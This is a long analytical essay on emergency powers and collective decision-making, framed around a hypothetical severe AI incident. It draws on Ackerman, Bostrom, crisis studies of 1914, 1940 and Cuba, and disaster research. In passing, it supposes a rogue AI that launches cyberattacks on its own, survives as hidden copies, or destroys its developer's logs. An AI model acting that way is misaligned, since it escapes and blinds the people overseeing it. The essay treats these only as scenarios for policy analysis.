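Switzerland kept building nuclear shelters for decades without an attack to prompt it, which is evidence against the claim that democracies cannot prepare for a distant danger. But Switzerland is small and rich, and a shelter has a fairly clear purpose. Scarry's other examples also concern familiar hazards. People can practise CPR because hearts stop in much the same way each time, whereas the first severe AI incident might not resemble anything people had practised for.

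Honig compares Scarry's cases with AIDS, a new disease that the US government treated with indifference in the 1980s. There were no protocols for it, and activists had to press officials and drug companies into acting. This was a collective response to an unfamiliar emergency, but it took years.

Scarry has a partial answer in the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan. She told Johnson that the city's neighbourhood associations had never practised for an earthquake. Their members had swept streets and looked after elderly residents together, and when the earthquake came they cleared rubble together. Habits of cooperation may therefore carry over to a danger nobody planned for. They would help more with feeding a town during a long blackout than with finding a fault in an AI model, which few residents could do however well they cooperated.

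### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, accepts that the executive has to act first but worries about the months afterwards. In 2004, he expected terrorist attacks to recur, each followed by harsher laws that politicians would never repeal. He thought a strict defence of every right would not stop this, because frightened voters would ignore it. He proposed giving governments broad powers for a short time and making each renewal harder to obtain.

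| Stage of the emergency | Approval needed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Executive alone | One week at most, or two if the legislature is not sitting |
| First vote | Simple majority | Two to three months |
| Second vote | 60% | Two months |
| Third vote | 70% | Two months |
| Every later vote | 80% | Two months each time |

Ackerman calls this the "supermajoritarian escalator". The 80% rule applies after roughly six to eight months, and from then on 21 members of a 100-seat chamber can end the emergency by voting against it. Few causes keep the support of four-fifths of a divided legislature for long, so most emergencies would end unless attacks continued.

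He expects the rule to change how people behave well before that. A president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use the powers sparingly. The ruling party finds it harder to campaign as the nation's saviour when the emergency depends on its rivals' consent. The rule also helps legislators who dislike the emergency but fear looking weak. They can vote for it at first, when it would pass anyway, and later oppose it by saying that they have already supported it twice. Because the executive might hide its mistakes to win these votes, Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. He would also compensate innocent people the government had detained.

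American law does almost the opposite. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can renew an emergency every year without a vote. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has in practice needed two-thirds of both houses to end one the president wants to keep. In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end Trump's border emergency, but it continued. Under Ackerman's rules, it would have lapsed within two weeks because it lacked majority support.

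Some lawyers object to having separate rules for emergencies at all. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) criticise fashionable talk of leaving the constitution behind in grave emergencies. Their worry is reasonable, since a government with a ready-made emergency procedure may be more tempted to use it, but the American record suggests that governments that lack a good procedure use a bad one instead.

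Ackerman's reasoning implies that his proposal suits near-existential incidents less well than terrorism. He argues that even an attack like September 11 does not threaten the existence of a Western democracy, and that emergency powers should mainly reassure the public while the state prevents a second strike. After a near-existential incident, a real danger might last for years. If inactive copies of a hostile AI system survived on scattered machines, 21% of a legislature could end the restrictions keeping them inactive.

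Legislators might also be dead or unable to meet. Ackerman would make special arrangements for this and cites Germany, whose constitution lets a joint committee stand in for both chambers. An even harder problem is that an executive can do something irreversible in the first week, while it is acting alone. Ackerman's rules would limit a long shutdown of the country's networks, but they would take effect too late to stop a missile strike on a foreign data centre.

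### Whether governments give the powers back

People on both sides tend to argue from famous cases, which support different conclusions. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and formally ended it two years later, but parliament had by then moved several of the powers into ordinary law, so the police kept much of what they had gained. The United States never formally ended the emergency that Bush declared after September 11. His successors renewed it every year for more than two decades.

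In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. Erosion here means a decline in democratic qualities, which is much less severe than a collapse into dictatorship. The increase is relative, so if 4 in 100 democracies eroded in a normal year, 7 in 100 would erode in a year under a state of emergency. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), covered the same number of countries and the same years but put the increase at 59%, so the estimate depends a good deal on the details of the analysis.

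The earlier version compares states of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse. Weak democracies may simply declare more emergencies. To see how much this could matter, suppose emergencies do no harm, and each year 2% of strong democracies and 8% of weak ones decline whether or not they are under one. Suppose also that weak democracies spend half their time under emergencies and strong ones a tenth.

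| | Years under emergency | Declines | Years without emergency | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong democracies | 100 | 2 | 900 | 18 |
| Weak democracies | 500 | 40 | 500 | 40 |
| All | 600 | 42 (7.0%) | 1,400 | 58 (4.1%) |

In this example, someone who compared only the totals would find declines 69% more likely under emergencies, even though emergencies cause none of them. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing otherwise similar countries, but they can rarely remove it. Lührmann and Rooney's finding is good evidence that a state of emergency is a warning sign, but weaker evidence that ending emergencies sooner would have saved those democracies.

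Natural disasters allow a somewhat better comparison, because a government cannot cause an earthquake in order to seize power. Bjørnskov and Voigt compared disasters in countries with different constitutional rules on emergencies. After allowing for a disaster's severity, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages, although they had expected stronger powers to help. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments used the disaster as a pretext to gain power. Basic human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

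This finding counts most against the view that emergencies should be left to the executive, because it concerns lives as well as liberty. It does not prove that the powers caused deaths, since countries that give their leaders wide powers may also have worse buildings or hospitals, and no study can account for every such difference. However, presidential democracies saved more lives than parliamentary ones, so a strong executive may be useful in a disaster even if easy access to emergency powers is not.

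Emergency powers may not be the main way a crisis damages democracy. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism does more harm by encouraging governments to build up a repressive state and by making politics more hostile to opponents. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government has supplemented formal emergency powers with presidential orders that amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A rule like Ackerman's would not apply to these orders, because the government never declared an emergency.

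### Emergency powers during Covid-19

The pandemic led governments almost everywhere to use exceptional powers at about the same time. Kemp (2021), in *The 'Stomp Reflex'*, counts 32 countries that used their armed forces or military orders to enforce pandemic rules. He uses "stomp reflex" to mean politicians' tendency to reach for more power in a crisis. Enforcement varied widely even among neighbouring democracies. According to Counsel's *Emergency State*, police in England and Wales issued one fine for every 500 people, compared with one for every 80 in France and, at first, one for every 43 in Spain.

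The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that measures democracy, tracked these measures in 144 countries from March 2020. It recorded violations of democratic standards, such as emergency measures with no time limit, restrictions on parliament, abusive policing and attacks on press freedom. Governments that committed more violations did not clearly have fewer deaths. The comparison is uncertain because some governments hid deaths, but the data do not support the idea that saving lives required breaking democratic limits. The data also do not show whether lawful restrictions worked, because a strict lockdown that parliament had approved for a fixed period would not count as a violation.

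Supporters of executive action can fairly point out that governments had lifted nearly all their lockdown rules by the start of 2023. But lockdowns were unpopular and expensive, so leaders had their own reasons to end them. A government has much less reason to give up a power to monitor private messages or take control of a company's computers. Emergency measures against AI would probably include powers of this kind, so the end of the lockdowns is weak evidence that those measures would end too.

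### When the prospect of catastrophe is enough

The public can lose its say in decisions before any catastrophe happens, and Scarry thinks nuclear weapons have already had this effect. In a 2018 interview with Rachel Ablow, she discusses her argument that these weapons are incompatible with democracy because governments deploy them in a way that makes it impossible for the population to consent to their use. An American president can order a launch alone, within minutes. She told Johnson that presidents with this power grew impatient with asking permission for smaller wars, and that the United States has not formally declared war since the invention of nuclear weapons. The timing fits, but there are other explanations. Countries in general stopped declaring war after 1945, when the UN Charter restricted the use of force.

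Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) shows how the same reasoning could extend to other technologies. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been harmless or mixed in their effects, but one day someone might draw a black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which is well within the near-existential range. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from simple materials, and a few people out of billions would use one.

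Bostrom argues that such a world could be safe only with extremely effective policing to stop individuals and strong global governance to restrain states. As an example of such policing, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. The argument goes further than Rossiter's because the danger has no end date. Nobody could ever announce that the last catastrophic technology had been invented, so a government that accepted the argument would have no obvious time to give its powers back.

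Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worry about this kind of reasoning in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that the most influential approach to existential risk rests on moral views that few people share, and that it recommends dangerous ways of preventing catastrophe. Governments could use its claims to justify exceptional security measures, as they have done with other threats. Cremer and Kemp want a more diverse group of people to study these risks and the public to have a say in the resulting policies.

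The political scientist David Runciman raises a related concern in *How Democracy Ends* (2018). When the survival of humanity is at stake, democracy can start to seem secondary, and experts may treat voters as another source of risk. Voters, meanwhile, find it hard to engage with a disaster that nobody has experienced. His earlier book, *The Confidence Trap* (2013), gives the other side an argument. Democracies have survived so many crises that they expect they always will, so they put off hard decisions. This habit has mostly been harmless because they had time to recover, but they might not have that time after losing control of an advanced AI system.

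Bostrom's defenders can reply that he describes a possibility without campaigning for it. He says that such a surveillance system could lead to worldwide tyranny, which would be a catastrophe of its own. He also claims only that if black balls exist, a society that refuses strong policing accepts a high chance of devastation. Calling the policing undemocratic does not reduce that chance. The critics need to show either that such technologies are unlikely or that people can control them by milder means. Wider participation may help with milder control, since a public that helped to choose a restriction is more likely to obey it. But the public could not debate everything openly, because publishing some details of these technologies would be dangerous.

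The history of nuclear weapons also gives the critics less support than Scarry suggests. Public alarm about radioactive fallout in the 1950s helped produce the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which the US Senate debated and then approved by 80 votes to 19. People had time to argue about testing, and did so for years. The treaty left the president with sole authority to order a launch.

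## How leaders decided in grave international crises

Leaving emergencies to the executive makes sense only if a few leaders under extreme pressure can still decide reasonably well, and researchers disagree about whether they can. Some think fear and lack of time make leaders consult fewer people and stick to what they know, while others think a grave enough danger makes them more careful. No head of government has yet faced the possible loss of the country in an AI incident, so the evidence comes from experiments and confrontations between states.

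### The threat-rigidity thesis

The management scholars Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed threat rigidity in 1981. They thought individuals, groups and organisations react to a threat in much the same way. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of their paper, a threat narrows the information people use and tightens control, and together these effects push people towards the response they have practised most. For example, officials who have always traced cyberattacks to a foreign state might blame one for an attack that an AI system carried out on its own.

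Staw and his co-authors expected a threat to make a group close ranks only when the group blames it on something outside and believes it can win. If the group blames itself or expects to lose, they predicted more dissent, weaker leadership and looser control. They also thought that falling back on a familiar response could be right when circumstances had changed only a little. It becomes dangerous when past experience no longer applies, which might be the case after the first severe AI incident.

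These qualifications make the thesis more believable but harder to test. It can explain both a group that unites and a group that splits, unless someone recorded beforehand whether the members expected to win. Staw and his co-authors ran no experiment of their own but drew on earlier research, much of it on individuals in the 1940s and 1950s. More than forty years later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) found in *Old Habits Die Hard* that the theory was popular but little developed, and that researchers still needed to clarify which threats make people rigid.

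### What experiments found

Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested the claim that control passes upwards. They told 78 students at a US Navy technical school that each would work with a partner, who was in fact an actor on videotape. Each student believed that the partner ranked either above or below them. The students judged which of two chequered patterns contained more white, saw the partner's answer, and could then change their own. To create stress, the experimenters told half the students that they should expect tear gas during the task and that only their own score would count for the team.

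Senior students, who were in charge, and junior students both gave way to their partner more often under stress. When they disagreed with the partner, senior students kept their own answer 73% of the time without stress and 60% with it. Junior students gave way more often than senior students in both conditions, keeping their own answer 57% of the time without stress and 41% with it. If stress centralises control, junior students should have given way more often under stress, as they did, but senior students should have given way less often.

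This result is encouraging about leaders but less so about their staff. Driskell and Salas also describe a flight simulation in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated while landing. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over. A leader willing to listen gets little help from advisers afraid to contradict him. The pattern experiment also cannot show whether listening improved the answers, because the patterns had no right answer.

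In other experiments, threat made people perform worse, but not always by making them rigid. Silston et al. (2023) found that people who could see a threat took longer routes and were worse at finding a way round obstacles, which fits the rigidity thesis. In *The effects of threat on complex decision-making* (Laycock, Schofield and McCall, 2024), participants made a series of choices to escape from a collapsing virtual building. Laycock's doctoral thesis reports that people under threat scored lower, but were less likely to repeat the same choice and reacted more to short-term rewards. A government that behaved like this would change its policy after every piece of news, which in a crisis could do as much harm as refusing to change it at all.

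Groups may be more rigid than individuals when their members already disagree. Across three studies, *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* finds that members who felt threatened by a disagreement held on to their first opinions more and processed information with more bias than members who saw it as a challenge. But researchers can't ethically make people in an experiment believe that millions will die if they choose wrongly, so they have also studied leaders who did believe something like this.

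### Procedure and outcome in 19 crises

*Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) examined how American presidents decided in 19 crises between 1945 and 1975. It looked for seven signs of poor decision-making: considering too few options, considering too few aims, ignoring the risks of the favoured option, searching badly for information, interpreting it with bias, failing to reconsider rejected options, and making no detailed plans for carrying out the decision or for what to do if it failed. Outside experts rated each outcome by its effect on vital American interests and on international conflict. Crises with more of these signs tended to end worse on both measures.

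Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, challenged the study by looking closely at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the best-documented of the 19. Welch argued that the study used sources that now appeared incomplete, and questioned its criteria and conclusions. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. A mistake about one crisis would not overturn a pattern across 19, but if the sources were incomplete even for Cuba, they were probably no better for less famous crises.

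Later studies support part of the finding. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, with 21 experts rating the outcomes. The outcomes were related to how leaders organised their group and handled information, and very little to features of the situation. This counts against the idea that pressure itself ruins decisions, although few crises in those years were as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis. An earlier study, *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), traced poor handling of information partly to the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership or methodical procedure, both of which a government can work on before an emergency.

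In *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, however, Choi and Kim (1999) found that signs of poor decision-making did not predict how well 30 teams performed in crises inside organisations. One set of symptoms of groupthink, the tendency of a close group to value agreement over a critical look at its plans, was associated with better performance. A team that already has a good plan may gain from agreeing quickly, so careful procedure probably matters most when the first idea is bad.

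None of these studies can show that good procedure caused the good outcomes. A crisis with little time and no attractive options can cause both a hasty discussion and a bad result. A president who has already decided to use force has little reason to look for alternatives, so the poor procedure may result from the decision. The written record can also mislead, because people describe a decision more kindly when it turned out well. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, early accounts of that crisis portrayed a heroic president and his brother making the Soviets back down. Anyone rating Kennedy's procedure from those accounts would have rated it highly partly because he succeeded.

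### The complexity of leaders' messages

*Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (Suedfeld and Tetlock, 1977) avoided some of these difficulties by scoring what governments wrote during crises. Integrative complexity measures how far a text recognises different sides of a question and connects them, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. A message demanding that the other side give in by Saturday would score near the bottom, while one that acknowledges both sides' fears and proposes a trade to reduce them would score much higher.

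Suedfeld and Tetlock compared two crises that led to war, in 1914 and in Korea in 1950, with three that ended peacefully: Morocco in 1911, Berlin in 1948 and Cuba in 1962. They found that leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that ended in war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 but rose in 1962, which suggests that extreme pressure does not always simplify people's thinking.

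This evidence is weaker than the number of messages makes it look, because the messages come from only five crises. Even if complexity had nothing to do with war, the two that led to war would have the lowest scores by chance one time in ten.

It is also uncertain whether simple thinking leads to war, because leaders who have already chosen war have less reason to write subtle letters. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977), in *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, found that UN speeches about the Middle East, except Soviet ones, became less complex in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973. Suedfeld and Bluck (1988), in *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks*, suggest that a drop in the complexity of a government's statements may help to predict a surprise attack. But a government planning such an attack has normally already decided on it, so the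 decision may well explain the simpler language.

Leaders also choose their words for an audience. Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995) found in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* that American leaders' private remarks were significantly more complex than their public ones. In private they stayed moderately complex even at the most dangerous moments. But complex language does not guarantee good judgement. Tetlock and Anthony Tyler later found that Winston Churchill spoke about Nazi Germany in simpler terms than Neville Chamberlain, who misjudged Hitler much more seriously.

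Morrison (2023), in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, studied leaders of the three main great powers and found that their integrative complexity was higher when a crisis threatened a country's existence or risked grave damage to it, but lower when violence had set the crisis off. Leaders with low complexity also responded more extremely, but this link was no longer significant after allowing for the violence and the gravity of the threat. The Cuban missile crisis was a grave threat that began without violence. An AI catastrophe that had already killed many people would combine a grave threat with violence, so leaders might not think about it as carefully as Kennedy and his advisers thought about Cuba.

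### Three crises compared

Individual cases cannot establish cause either, but they show when leaders changed their minds and what prompted the change. In July 1914, European governments escalated a crisis over an assassination into a world war. In May 1940, British ministers debated whether to ask about peace terms while the German army was defeating France. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over nuclear missiles in Cuba.

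| | July 1914 | British War Cabinet, May 1940 | Cuba, October 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 37 days from the assassination to Britain's entry, with ultimatums of 48 hours or less near the end | Three days | Six days in secret, then six in public |
| People consulted | A few in each capital, meeting separately | Five members, then about 25 other ministers | About a dozen regular advisers to the president |
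| Information | Slow telegrams and wrong guesses about other countries' intentions | Great doubt about whether the army could escape | Good photographs of missile sites, but serious gaps about Soviet forces |
| Room for second thoughts | Very little once armies mobilised | Several meetings before a choice that would be hard to reverse | A blockade left other choices open |

### July 1914

A Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914. The leaders of Austria-Hungary had more than three weeks before they sent Serbia an ultimatum, so lack of time does not explain their choice. Most of them wanted a war with Serbia, and by 6 July Germany had promised to support them. They wrote demands that they expected Serbia to reject and gave it 48 hours to answer. In this case, the message was simple and rigid because they had decided weeks earlier to seek a war.

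Time pressure mattered more in the last week, when several leaders hesitated. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany read Serbia's conciliatory reply on 28 July and thought it removed every reason for war. He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade and then negotiate. His chancellor passed on a weakened version of this proposal late, and Austria-Hungary declared war that day. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation of the Russian army, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm, and approved it again the next day when his ministers and generals pressed him.

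The armies had only a few detailed plans, which left little room for such changes of mind. On 1 August Wilhelm heard, wrongly, that Britain might stay neutral if Germany did not attack France. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. This fits the threat-rigidity thesis quite well, though the generals had created the rigidity years earlier by preparing so few alternatives.

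European governments also had a way to deliberate together and did not use it. In 1912 and 1913, ambassadors of the great powers met in London and helped stop two Balkan wars from spreading. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed a similar conference on 26 July 1914, but Germany refused. Historians still disagree about whether German leaders wanted a general war or only accepted the risk of one. If they wanted it, better discussion within each capital would not have been enough to stop them.

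### Three days in May 1940

By 26 May 1940, German forces had trapped most of the British army near Dunkirk and France was close to defeat. Churchill had been prime minister for 16 days. His War Cabinet had five members: himself, Chamberlain, the foreign secretary Lord Halifax, and Clement Attlee and Arthur Greenwood of the Labour Party. The cabinet met nine times in three days.

Halifax wanted to find out, through Italy, whether Hitler would offer terms that left Britain independent. Churchill replied that Hitler's terms would be unacceptable, and that asking for them would damage the country's will to fight. But he also said at one point that he would gladly give up some territory to escape the danger if Britain could keep its independence. Halifax thought Churchill was reasoning badly and considered resigning. Chamberlain at first saw some merit in Halifax's proposal but moved towards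 Churchill's view.

On the evening of 28 May, Churchill spoke to about 25 ministers outside the War Cabinet, who strongly supported fighting on. He reported this to the War Cabinet, and that ended Halifax's proposal. By the end of that day, ships had brought home only about 25,000 of the roughly 338,000 soldiers eventually evacuated from Dunkirk, so the ministers could not have based their decision on the success of the evacuation.

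These men had a real argument despite the extreme danger. The episode does not clearly refute the threat-rigidity thesis, however, because the thesis predicts dissent in a group that doubts it can win. Churchill also had some control over the result, since he chose when to bring in the other ministers and what to tell them.

A good outcome does not prove good reasoning either. The historian David Reynolds argues that Churchill chose the right policy for the wrong reasons. British leaders thought the German economy was badly strained and hoped the United States would soon enter the war, but it did not do so for another 18 months. If the same five people had known the truth, they might have found Halifax more convincing.

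### Thirteen days over Cuba

President John F. Kennedy learned on the morning of 16 October 1962 that a spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He gathered a group of advisers later known as ExComm and secretly recorded many of its meetings. Historians can use the transcripts to check what the participants later said about themselves. Welch and Blight describe such documents in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* as a rare glimpse of how the US government made decisions during the crisis.

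On the first day, Kennedy wanted to destroy the missiles from the air. His advisers discussed a strike on the missiles alone, a wider attack on airfields and defences, and a full invasion. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, raised the possibility of a naval blockade. Over the next few days, objections to a strike accumulated. It would kill Soviet soldiers, and the Soviet Union might respond by seizing West Berlin. Some advisers compared a surprise attack on a small country to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor.

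The group moved towards caution unevenly. The military chiefs unanimously recommended an air strike on 19 October, and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, argued for one that day. On 20 October Kennedy favoured the blockade. The next morning, the general who would have commanded the strike told him that it would probably destroy at most 90% of the missiles the Americans had found. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October and called it a "quarantine", because a blockade is legally an act of war.

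The blockade could not remove missiles that were already in Cuba, but it gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to reconsider. On 26 October he offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade. A second message the next day also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Most of Kennedy's advisers opposed this trade, but he thought many people would find it reasonable. That evening his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months. Only a few members of ExComm knew about this offer. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw his missiles.

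ExComm therefore helped Kennedy most in the first week, when members' objections turned him away from an air strike. At the end, he avoided war partly by disagreeing with much of the group and keeping a secret from it. Some danger remained after 28 October. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* describes several more weeks of private argument over Soviet bombers in Cuba and the inspection of the departing missiles.

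### Unknown dangers and luck

Kennedy and his advisers did not know that the Soviet Union had also brought about 100 short-range nuclear weapons to Cuba, some of them for use against an invasion. They believed about 10,000 Soviet troops were on the island, but there were more than 40,000. Most Americans learned of the short-range weapons only in 1992. An air strike followed by an invasion, which several advisers had recommended after careful thought, might have started a nuclear war.

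Events on 27 October also went beyond what either leader had ordered. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow and killed its pilot. ExComm had agreed days earlier to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but Kennedy chose to wait. When another American plane strayed over Soviet territory, both sides sent up fighters. The American fighters carried nuclear missiles, but they did not meet the Soviet fighters.

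On the same day, US Navy ships dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The Americans did not know the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov and others calmed him. Historians disagree about how close the crew came to firing it.

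The Cuban missile crisis ended well, but that alone does not make it a model. Kennedy later put the chance of war between one in three and one in two. If it was one in three, leaders who faced three such crises would avoid war in all of them only about 30% of the time. Good deliberation probably improved the odds, but one success is little evidence of how much. In *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Dobbs notes that many accounts of the crisis are incomplete and that some scholars doubt its value as a guide for leaders today.

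### The hotline and the test ban

Slow communication had added to the danger. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full, and two days later he had his reply read on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline, which opened in August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so leaders had to write their messages.

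In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiations had begun in 1958 and had stalled mainly over inspections, a problem the treaty avoided by leaving underground tests legal. People had also suggested a hotline before the Cuban missile crisis, so the two agreements support the view that a frightening event can speed up existing proposals.

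The agreements did not make either side give up weapons. The Soviet Union had about 3,300 nuclear warheads in 1962 and about 40,000 in 1986. Some Soviet officials had concluded that weakness had forced them to retreat, and wanted never to be in that position again. So both governments took the warning seriously, but used it to justify an arms race as well as to make another accident less likely.

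### From a few people to many governments

ExComm weighed options well, but it was a poor example of a deliberate collective response. Its members worked for the same president, all wanted the missiles removed, and did not have to agree, because Kennedy could decide without them. Governments responding together to an AI incident would have different aims, and none could give the others orders. They might discuss the danger as carefully as ExComm did and still fail to authorise anything.

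Kennedy consulted almost nobody outside his own government before deciding. When his envoy brought the news to Charles de Gaulle, the French president asked whether he was being consulted or informed, and the envoy admitted he was being informed. The people of Cuba and Turkey had no say in Kennedy and Khrushchev's bargain over missiles in their countries. That probably made the bargain easier to reach, and few people would have preferred a nuclear war, but two men still made a decision about the survival of many millions.

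More participants would not necessarily have meant more caution. Kennedy told congressional leaders about the blockade two hours before he announced it, and some of them argued for an invasion. Latin American governments showed that many states could act quickly once they had a definite proposal. The Organization of American States approved the blockade on 23 October, within a day of the announcement and with no votes against. Its approval gave the blockade more legitimacy, but Kennedy had already made the choice.

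The cases also suggest that including more people is less useful if each group deliberates alone. In 1914 ministers, generals and monarchs in several capitals considered the crisis but often had to guess what the others would do. Kennedy and Khrushchev also guessed wrong about each other, then corrected some of their mistakes through letters and private meetings. In an AI crisis, a company, its home government and a rival government might each reach a sensible conclusion from its own records and still take measures that undermined the others'.

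### When days become hours

Kennedy believed that having time to deliberate had changed his decision. In a television interview in December 1962, he said that if the group had needed to act within the first 24 hours, it would probably not have chosen as prudently. The recordings support him, since on the first day he expected to attack the missiles. The strongest evidence against the attack, including the general's admission that some missiles would survive, reached him only after several days.

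More time does not always help. Austria-Hungary's leaders spent weeks preparing for a war with Serbia, and most of them did not use that time to reconsider. Extra time is useful when people are willing to change their minds and someone is gathering new information. With AI, an extra day would help if engineers spent it checking the developer's logs, but a rogue system could also use the day to destroy those logs.

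When people have only minutes to decide, they can hardly deliberate as a group. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that anyone would begin a nuclear war with so few, and ground radar had detected nothing. He correctly reported a false alarm. Nobody had time to assemble an ExComm, so the response depended heavily on one tired officer's judgement and on how many missiles the system had falsely reported.

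An AI incident that became irreversible within hours would give leaders more time than Petrov had but less than Kennedy had. Officials might have time for one meeting, with only the developer's first guess about the cause and the options they already knew. Working under similar limits, ExComm planned at its first meetings to bomb missile sites in Cuba. No one present knew that Soviet troops there had nuclear weapons for fighting off an invasion.

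## Whether governments and societies kept working under mass loss

The leaders of 1914, 1940 and 1962 feared enormous losses, but they made their decisions with their staff alive and ministries open. Evidence about what happens after such losses comes from plagues, bombed cities and earthquakes. After mass death, a collective response could fail because ordinary people stop cooperating with one another or because the state loses the ability to decide and act.

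### How rarely the public panics

Sociologists have looked for panic in disasters since the early 1950s and have found very little, although disaster films and many emergency plans assume that crowds panic. The National Opinion Research Center (NORC) sent interviewers to disasters across the United States. *The NORC Research on the Arkansas Tornado* describes the largest of these field studies, of a 1952 tornado. Almost everyone there had heard of someone losing property to looters. But according to Atomic Skies (2014), a blog on nuclear history, the researchers found only two thefts for personal gain, of a cash register and a grand piano, although many onlookers took small souvenirs.

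Charles Fritz, who worked on the NORC studies, asked in *Disasters and Mental Health* (written in 1961, published in 1996) why large disasters produce such mentally healthy conditions. He thought shared danger gives people an urgent practical purpose and makes differences of rank matter less for a while.

E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, studied panic for decades. In *The Sociology of Panic* (2001), he explains that many researchers use "panic" for flight in which people abandon even their strongest obligations, such as parents leaving young children behind. Panic in this sense requires some hope of escape, so miners trapped underground do not panic.

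Famous accounts of panic seem exaggerated. At most 12% of the audience for a 1938 American radio play about an invasion from Mars thought it might be news, though newspapers reported that people had fled their homes. In the 1970s, Swedish radio broadcast a fictional accident at a nuclear plant, and the media reported widespread panic within the hour. A careful survey later found that fewer than 10% of listeners had believed the broadcast, fewer than 1% had acted on it and none had fled. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied real dangers, including a 1977 nightclub fire in Kentucky that killed 165 people, and found that most people caught in the fire had cooperated with those around them.

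Quarantelli told the sociologist Lee Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had produced only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic. But Clarke (2002) admits in *Panic* that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there are no proper statistics. Most of the disasters in this research were also local and brief, and help came from undamaged towns nearby. The research is good evidence that people will help their neighbours on the first day, but much weaker evidence that they will still do so after a year of hunger.

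People can also do great harm without panicking. After an earthquake destroyed much of Tokyo and Yokohama in 1923, residents set up roadblocks and, along with soldiers and police, murdered thousands of Koreans because of false rumours that Koreans were setting fires and poisoning wells. These vigilantes were working together, not running away, so they would not count as panicking.

### Panic among officials

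In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) examine how people in power behave, rather than the public. They suggest that elites may fear public panic, cause panic or panic themselves, drawing examples from their research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive".

Officials who expect panic may hide bad news. According to Clarke, during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, representatives of the power company did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the situation was, because they wanted to limit panic. Such secrecy hinders the start of a collective response because other people cannot check the facts or weigh the options. Officials may also treat survivors as a threat. In New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, the mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to leave search and rescue and deal with looting.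 *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* cites research that attributes many additional deaths to the coercive response to Katrina.

The evidence for elite panic is weaker than the evidence that the public stays calm. Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini (2026), in *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, reviewed 21 studies of police, firefighters and other responders. They conclude that false beliefs about panic and looting lead responders to centralise control and withhold information. But 13 of the studies were theoretical, and only one directly compared people who believed the myths with people who did not. None tested whether responders who reject the myths act differently in a real disaster. Officials who withhold information may also have other motives, such as hiding their mistakes.

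### England during the Black Death

Plague reached England in 1348 and killed perhaps a third to half of the population within about two years. The king's chancellor died in May 1349, and the new archbishop of Canterbury died in August. King Edward III survived and replaced the chancellor within a month of his death.

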